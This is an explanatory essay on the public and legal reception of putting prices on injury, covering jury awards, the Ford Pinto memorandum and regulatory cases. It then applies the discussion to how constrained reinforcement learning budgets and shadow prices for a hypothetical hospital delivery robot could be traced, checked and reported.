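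Viscusi sees the same pattern in real cases. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8 billion in punitive damages on General Motors after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. It did so partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. Another jury imposed $250 million on Chrysler after a six-year-old died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost Chrysler $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi suspects that in such cases jurors compare the 50 cents with the child's death, ignoring how many vehicles need the part and how unlikely the accident is.

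The Chrysler case is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the company had calculated that hiding the defect and fighting lawsuits would be cheaper than admitting the problem and fixing it. Jurors could punish the company for that without objecting to cost-benefit analysis in general.

Also, Viscusi's participants were answering a survey, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. In a later experiment, described in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages*, awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial, so a company may reduce the penalty by explaining its analysis better. Other scholars dispute this research. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a basis for changing the law.

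### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The most famous example of a company pricing lives is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for the deaths would cost less than an $11 improvement to each car. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* cites the uproar over that decision as a reason not to be surprised by Viscusi's results.

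The legal scholar Gary Schwartz examined the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford did write a memorandum with the $11 figure, but it was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered cars and light trucks across the whole American market, and Ford sent it to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The value of about $200,000 per death came from NHTSA.

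Ford may still have been wrong to sell the car with that fuel tank, but the memorandum doesn't record that decision. Most people who have heard of the memorandum probably think it does, and a company that writes down a price for injuries can't control how people later use that price.

### A price from a regulator

People may be more tolerant when a public body weighs the costs and benefits. *The Expressiveness of Regulatory Trade-Offs* (Chen, 2021) reports three experiments on how people respond when regulators justify a policy this way, and found no evidence of general hostility to using costs and benefits to decide how to save lives. In the last experiment, some participants learned that they were expected to defend the sanctity of life, and then did so. Outrage may therefore depend partly on what people think others expect of them.

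Chen ran such a test in a 2017 dissertation. American truck drivers who had driven more than 70 hours in a week had to rest for 34 hours, including two periods from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. Chen had 1,004 people read a news story about a proposal to suspend the night-time part of the rule. In one version, the body proposing the suspension justified it with dollar figures for costs and benefits. In the other, the newspaper said only that it had asked for comment.

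Support was 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who saw the dollar figures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.44, so the figures could have reduced support only very slightly, if at all. When Chen adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education, the increase became statistically significant.

This was a fairly easy test for cost-benefit analysis, because the alternative was no explanation and the story credited the figures to independent university researchers. Chen also cites a Swedish study with a less favourable result. People were more opposed to a decision not to pay for safety barriers on a road when they were told, without figures, that officials had considered the cost and the number of commuters. Chen suggests that a trade-off may be more acceptable when people can see that the savings are large. This is hard to reconcile with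 Tetlock's view that stating the trade-off explicitly is the problem.

Chen's results are a good reason not to assume the public will reject any regulator who puts a dollar value on lives. They don't overturn the findings about Robert, who was deciding whether to save one particular child. They are also weak evidence about juries, which judge a private company after somebody has been hurt.

### Laws with and without weighing

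American law contains both approaches. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must set national air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider costs when it sets them. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that Congress had often expressly allowed costs to be considered elsewhere, so the Court should not read that permission into vague wording.

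Under the Flood Control Act of 1936, by contrast, the federal government should take part in flood-control projects only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed the estimated costs. By the mid-1940s, the Army Corps of Engineers was using cost-benefit analysis to decide which public works were worth building.

The Clean Air Act doesn't treat cost the same way throughout. Another provision lets the agency regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary", and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Court held that the agency had to consider cost before making that finding. Scalia wrote that imposing billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars' worth of benefits would not even be rational. But the Court did not require a formal analysis that put every cost and benefit in dollars.

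Congress can therefore forbid an agency to weigh costs when it sets a cap, but that doesn't settle where the cap should be. If a pollutant does some harm at every level, an official who sets the cap above zero needs a reason, and the law rules out the most obvious one, the cost of going lower.

### What a lawyer could find in the training file

Participants in these studies judged hospital directors, companies and public bodies, so applying the results to a trained robot is an inference. But a penalty weight is a written exchange rate between harm and performance. If the invented hospital used a weight of 5 and valued a point at $4, a lawyer could tell a jury that it had priced a serious injury at $20,000. If it had used $500,000 per serious injury instead, jurors might treat that figure as the starting point for a larger award. An engineer who compared seven weights would also leave a record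 of having thought about the price for a long time, and people were angrier with Robert when he deliberated for longer.

A budget of 0.01 contacts per trip isn't worded as an exchange, but a lawyer could still find one in the training log, where the multiplier would normally hover around 5. The hospital could truthfully say that nobody chose that number, but that might not persuade a jury.

A cap can also sound bad in court. "The hospital allowed its robot to hit ten people in every thousand trips" is an unfair but effective summary of an upper limit. A cap probably stops being easier to defend than a price once somebody asks why it isn't zero.

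### A real limit or a hidden price

Whether a cap deserves to be better received than a price depends on what the hospital would do if staying under the cap meant far fewer deliveries. Suppose builders close the back corridor, so the robot can only go through the waiting area or stay in its dock. To keep within 0.01 contacts per trip, it would have to stay in its dock two times out of three. The cap is a real limit if the hospital accepts this. A hospital that instead raises the cap to 0.03 to keep the medicine moving should say that it was weighing safety against speed all along.

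A real limit protects visitors in a way that a price doesn't, because it doesn't loosen when the pharmacy cares more about speed. People who refuse to let money decide whether Johnny lives seem to want this kind of protection.

Many of the budgets that researchers use would fail the test. Li and colleagues, for instance, set higher limits where harm is harder to avoid. If a hospital chose its budget that way and called it a safety limit, the public, which prefers caps, would reward the hospital for hiding the trade-off.

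The hospital may also be able to state the exchange in a form that people accept. If a slower route means that some patients get urgent medicine dangerously late, both options involve harm, and the choice is tragic instead of taboo. The hospital could say how many dangerously late doses it would accept to prevent one serious injury, and explain how it decided. Tetlock and colleagues' participants thought better of Robert when he took his time over a choice like that. But if the delivery points mostly represent savings on porters' wages, the hospital's choice is much closer to the one about the $1 million, and presenting it as tragic would be misleading.

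## Showing what a budget costs

To tell whether its cap is a real limit or a hidden trade-off against reward, a hospital has to know what it gives up by staying under the cap. An engineer can show this by training the robot at several budgets and plotting the best reward at each. The resulting curve is called the reward–cost frontier. People may also find it easier to pick a point on this curve than to name a number unprompted. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues argue in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, and that stating exact weights is especially hard for a committee whose members want different things.

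### The shadow price as a slope

Let J_r*(d) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most d. The Lagrangian charges the agent λ for each unit of cost above the budget and credits it λ for each unit below:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Suppose that at some multiplier λ*, the highest value of L over all policies is exactly J_r*(d). Then every policy π satisfies

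J_r(π) ≤ J_r*(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d)

If the hospital changes the budget to d′, every policy it may use has J_c(π) ≤ d′, and so

J_r*(d′) ≤ J_r*(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ*, which meets the frontier at d and never passes below it. Where the frontier is smooth, only the tangent does that, so

λ* = dJ_r*/dd

The multiplier is therefore the reward that the agent gains per unit of extra budget, for small changes.

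Such a multiplier exists if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same condition. The agent must also be free to choose at random. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) proves that the frontier then never falls as the budget loosens, and that each extra unit of budget gains no more reward than the one before. Randomness matters because an agent that chooses between two policies by coin toss gets the average of their rewards and costs, which removes any dip in the frontier between them. If the hospital forbids random choices, the frontier can have steps, and λ* need not match its slope. If the budget isn't binding, λ* is zero.

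The shadow price is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. For the hypothetical robot with two routes, it is 5 points per contact at every budget between 0.002 and 0.03, because the frontier between the routes is a straight line. If the cost function counted seconds of contact instead, the shadow price would be in points per second.

Even a correct shadow price doesn't determine the policy. At a weight of 5, for example, the robot's two routes tie. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent has to divide its time among three places, but at the correct multipliers it scores just as well by staying in one.

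### A frontier with three points

Suppose a British hospital buys the same hypothetical robot for a larger building, where it can combine many routes and speeds. The hospital's engineer trains the robot under three different budgets.

| Contacts allowed per 1,000 trips | On-time deliveries per 1,000 trips | On-time deliveries lost per contact avoided | Cost per serious injury avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
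| 20 | 980 | – | – |
| 10 | 960 | 2 | £20,000 |
| 5 | 920 | 8 | £80,000 |

Going from 10 contacts to 5 makes 40 more deliveries late, or 8 for each contact avoided. If a late delivery costs the hospital £10 and 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury, the price of avoiding one injury is

8 × £10 × 1,000 = £80,000

A manager who saw only the budget of 10 could not know that the next step down costs four times as much per injury prevented as the previous step. Even so, £80,000 is far less than the roughly £2.5 million that British pipeline operators use as the value of preventing a death. The table also makes it harder to repeat the Málaga students' mistake of asking for an unachievable combination.

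If the robot can mix the three policies, the frontier has a corner at 10, where any multiplier from 2 to 8 is correct. If the multiplier settled at 5 in training, a reader of the log could infer a price of £50,000 per injury. That is neither what the hospital saves by loosening the budget nor what it would pay to tighten it, so the hospital should report both of those figures.

### How engineers trace a frontier

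The simplest way to show a budget's effect is to train a separate policy for each budget, but this is slow and leaves gaps between the budgets tested. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead trained one policy that takes the budget as an input. They trained it at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. On five simulated tasks, its average excess over the budget ranged from 0.2 to 3.1.

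A comparison method blended separately trained policies. For a budget of 30, for example, it combined the policies for 20 and 40 in equal parts. In a task where a drone flies between boundaries, the best of these blends exceeded the budget by 48 on average, but it was safer than the single policy in a task where a four-legged robot runs. Training at six budgets instead of three reduced the drone's excess only to 30. A hospital could avoid this problem by choosing one of the two complete policies at random at the start of each trip, which makes the expected cost exactly the average of the two policies' costs.

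Other methods learn from recorded data. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent's actual cost closely followed the requested cost and stayed below it when the request was within the range of the data. If a hospital changes its definition of a contact, its old frontier no longer applies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) proposes a way to adapt quickly to a new cost function by learning the costs separately from how the surroundings behave.

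A third approach adjusts the budget during training. *Resilient Constrained Learning* points out that people often can't tell how much performance a requirement sacrifices until they solve the learning problem, and its method relaxes requirements while solving that problem. Ding and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer sets a provisional budget and a penalty for loosening it, and the algorithm loosens the budget until the added penalty would exceed the added reward.

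Suppose the British hospital starts with a budget of 5 contacts per 1,000 trips and sets a penalty of x²/2 on-time deliveries for raising the budget by x. Allowing one more contact then adds about x deliveries to the penalty. Up to a budget of 10, each extra contact allowed gains 8 on-time deliveries, which is more than it adds to the penalty. Beyond 10, each gains only 2 and adds about 5 to the penalty, so the algorithm stops at 10. If the hospital doubled the penalty, the algorithm would stop at 9.

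Ding and colleagues tested this only on small simulated problems. In one, a robot had to watch three areas under time requirements that it could not meet. An ordinary method left one area unwatched, while theirs relaxed the requirements and covered all three. Relaxing requirements this way is useful when nobody knows which ones can be met. But a budget that loosens like this is in effect a penalty that rises with each extra contact, so the hospital should publish the penalty along with the final figure of 10.

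### Why the implied price may be wrong

Stooke and colleagues explain why it is risky to read the shadow price straight from the multiplier in the training log. The policy is only partly trained at each update, so the multiplier can drift away from the right value even if it starts there. When cost and multiplier oscillate, they are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the multiplier peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. An engineer who stopped training when the robot met its budget would therefore read the multiplier when it is least accurate. Averaging the multiplier over many updates helps, as does comparing it with the slope between neighbouring points on the frontier.

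Those points are noisy too. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) counts how many of five training runs end within budget on each task, and one run for a simulated running robot ended at 10.9 against a budget of 10. Measuring the finished robot adds more noise. If the British hospital tested the policies for budgets of 10 and 5 over 1,000 trips each, it would expect about 10 contacts with the first and 5 with the second. The 95% margin on the difference is about 7.6 contacts, so the hospital could not be sure that the stricter policy was safer. With 20,000 trips each, the estimated price of the second step would still range from about £60,000 to £120,000 per injury, before counting the error in measured deliveries.

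Researchers sometimes use far fewer episodes. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) traces frontiers for a simulated truck from 500 settings of one agent, with five episodes for each. That may be enough for energy use, which can be measured in every episode. But a robot that averages 0.01 contacts per trip would finish five trips without a contact 95% of the time.

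A frontier also shows only what one algorithm achieved with one robot. If a better algorithm made 950 on-time deliveries instead of 920, still with 5 contacts, the second step would cost £20,000 per injury, and most of the original £80,000 would have been due to poor training. Restricting the kind of policy has a similar effect. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies fairness in automated decisions, finds that allowing random choices widens the range of attainable trade-offs in some settings.

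Ding and colleagues' result provides a partial check on the engineer's runs. Mixing the policies for 20 and 5 contacts would give 940 on-time deliveries at 10 contacts, so a run at a budget of 10 that produced only 930 would be below the true frontier.

Predictions can also fail when the system goes live. At Pinterest, managers choose how to balance two kinds of engagement from a frontier that engineers estimate from past traffic. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) evaluated 25 settings this way and tested three of them on live users for two weeks. The three settings ranked in the predicted order on both measures, with correlations of at least 0.986. But one setting that was predicted to raise views of related posts by 0.41% lowered them by 0.04%. In a second test, one policy was predicted to raise the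 share of posts that the least active users saved by 3.12%, but saves fell by 1.42%. Likewise, the hospital could easily rank its three budgets correctly and still get the price per injury badly wrong.

### Whether people judge better when they see the trade-off

In the most relevant experiment, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020, *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*) recruited 106 people online and analysed the answers of 99. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether a delivery robot's planned route through a building was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three alternative routes, with an explanation of what each would improve and worsen.

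The odds of a correct answer were about 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12), though the probability of a correct answer rose by a smaller factor. In the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot's route was the best, and from about 44% to 75% when it wasn't. Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

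People who saw only the results of a badly chosen plan spotted the problem 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and they were about as confident as people judging a good plan. This should worry a regulator, because a hospital that reports only its budget and measured contacts puts its regulator in much the same position.

However, Sukkerd and colleagues assigned participants preferences, stated as prices, and let them use a calculator. With the alternatives shown, participants could add up the costs and compare them. A hospital manager first has to decide what price to put on an injury, and the experiment didn't test whether seeing alternatives helps with that.

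Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, tested a program in which people set both a target and a strict limit for each aim. The program shows users a few attainable results, lets them adjust one number at a time, and shows what they would gain by loosening a limit slightly. Twenty-one online workers used it to choose magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. They trusted it more than three simpler methods based on ranking or comparing options, but rated it as more mentally demanding (3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the other methods).

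In a further experiment, showing people what a looser limit would gain raised a measure of confidence from 0.62 to 0.80. The measure is the round in which a good option first appeared divided by the round in which the person stopped, on the theory that confident people stop soon after seeing one. It also rises if the good option appears later, so it is weak evidence of confidence.

Chen and colleagues also had one expert plan radiotherapy for three past cervical cancer patients, balancing the dose to the tumour against the dose to five healthy regions. On a combined score, the expert's plans were 11% better than the plans doctors had approved, while the simpler methods gave plans about 20% worse. This task is much closer to a real safety decision than magazine covers are, but one expert's results can't show how well other people would do.

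Newer tools let people explore trade-offs in conversation. In one session with *ParetoChat* (2026), a user planning deliveries asked for a balanced plan, looked at the extremes, and then moved among the plans in between. The tool depends on its designers having chosen the right aims, and it can't yet help a group decide. Both limitations would matter in a hospital, where the pharmacy and the patients want different things, and where a fault that affects one model of wheelchair would not show up in any of the aims the tool compares.

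### Outrage and bargaining

Publishing the price would make a cap harder to defend. "£20,000 per serious injury" is an explicit taboo trade-off, and a hospital that printed it could expect angry letters. That is a reason to word the figure carefully, but a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator, who can't judge a cap without knowing what a tighter one would cost. For the public, the hospital could start with the physical exchange: a budget of 10 instead of 20 prevents ten contacts and makes 20 more deliveries late in every thousand trips. The price in pounds could come further down. Some people would still be angry, and they would be right to be if the hospital had stopped tightening the cap at £20,000 per injury when the next step would have cost only £80,000.

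A more practical worry is that the pharmacy will bargain over the budget. Once it knows that a budget of 20 would get 20 more deliveries per thousand there on time, it can ask for that budget. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) describes the same danger in language models with an adjustable balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, since anyone who controls the setting can push it towards less safe answers. *First-See-Then-Design*, by contrast, argues that fairness should be an openly negotiated trade-off instead of a rigid constraint.

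The frontier would help both sides in the British hospital. Patients' representatives could point out that a budget of 5 costs £80,000 per injury avoided and ask why the hospital hasn't adopted it. But the pharmacy will be represented at every meeting, unlike most of the visitors the robot might hit. The hospital should therefore agree a maximum budget with its regulator before anyone sees the frontier. Raising that maximum should require the regulator's approval, but managers should be free to choose a lower budget. The maximum matters most when the policy takes the budget as an input, because the budget can then be changed without retraining. Zhou and colleagues count this as an advantage for Pinterest, but on a hospital robot it would let someone double the permitted contacts in a few seconds.

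### A short reporting form

*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) notes that complete frontiers are often too large for people to take in. A hospital should therefore show only a few points. The other information a regulator needs fits on the same page.

| Line on the form | Entry for the invented British robot |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most 10 contacts per 1,000 trips, on average |
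| Event definition | Any touch between the robot and a person, however long it lasts. A new contact begins after two seconds without touching. |
| Measured cost | 8.5 contacts per 1,000 trips (95% interval 7.3 to 9.9), from 170 contacts in 20,000 trips. 948 deliveries per 1,000 were on time. |
| Neighbouring frontier points | 20 contacts with 980 on-time deliveries, and 5 contacts with 920. One algorithm, five training runs at each budget. |
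| Implied price | Loosening the budget to 20 would save £20,000 per extra serious injury. Tightening it to 5 would cost £80,000 per serious injury avoided. |
| Assumptions behind the price | £10 per late delivery, and 1 serious injury per 1,000 contacts |

The engineer trained this robot to a slightly stricter target so that the whole interval would fall below 10. That margin makes 12 more deliveries late per thousand trips.

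The hospital should attach a map of where the contacts happened and video of the robot operating under each budget. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns that policies with similar scores can behave very differently, so the right decision might differ for two robots that both have 8.5 contacts per 1,000 trips.

The assumptions need their own line because the price depends heavily on the share of contacts that cause a serious injury, as does a budget derived from an injury target. If that share were 1 in 10,000, tightening the budget to 5 would cost £800,000 per injury avoided, and a regulator who had been ready to insist on the tighter budget might reasonably change their mind.
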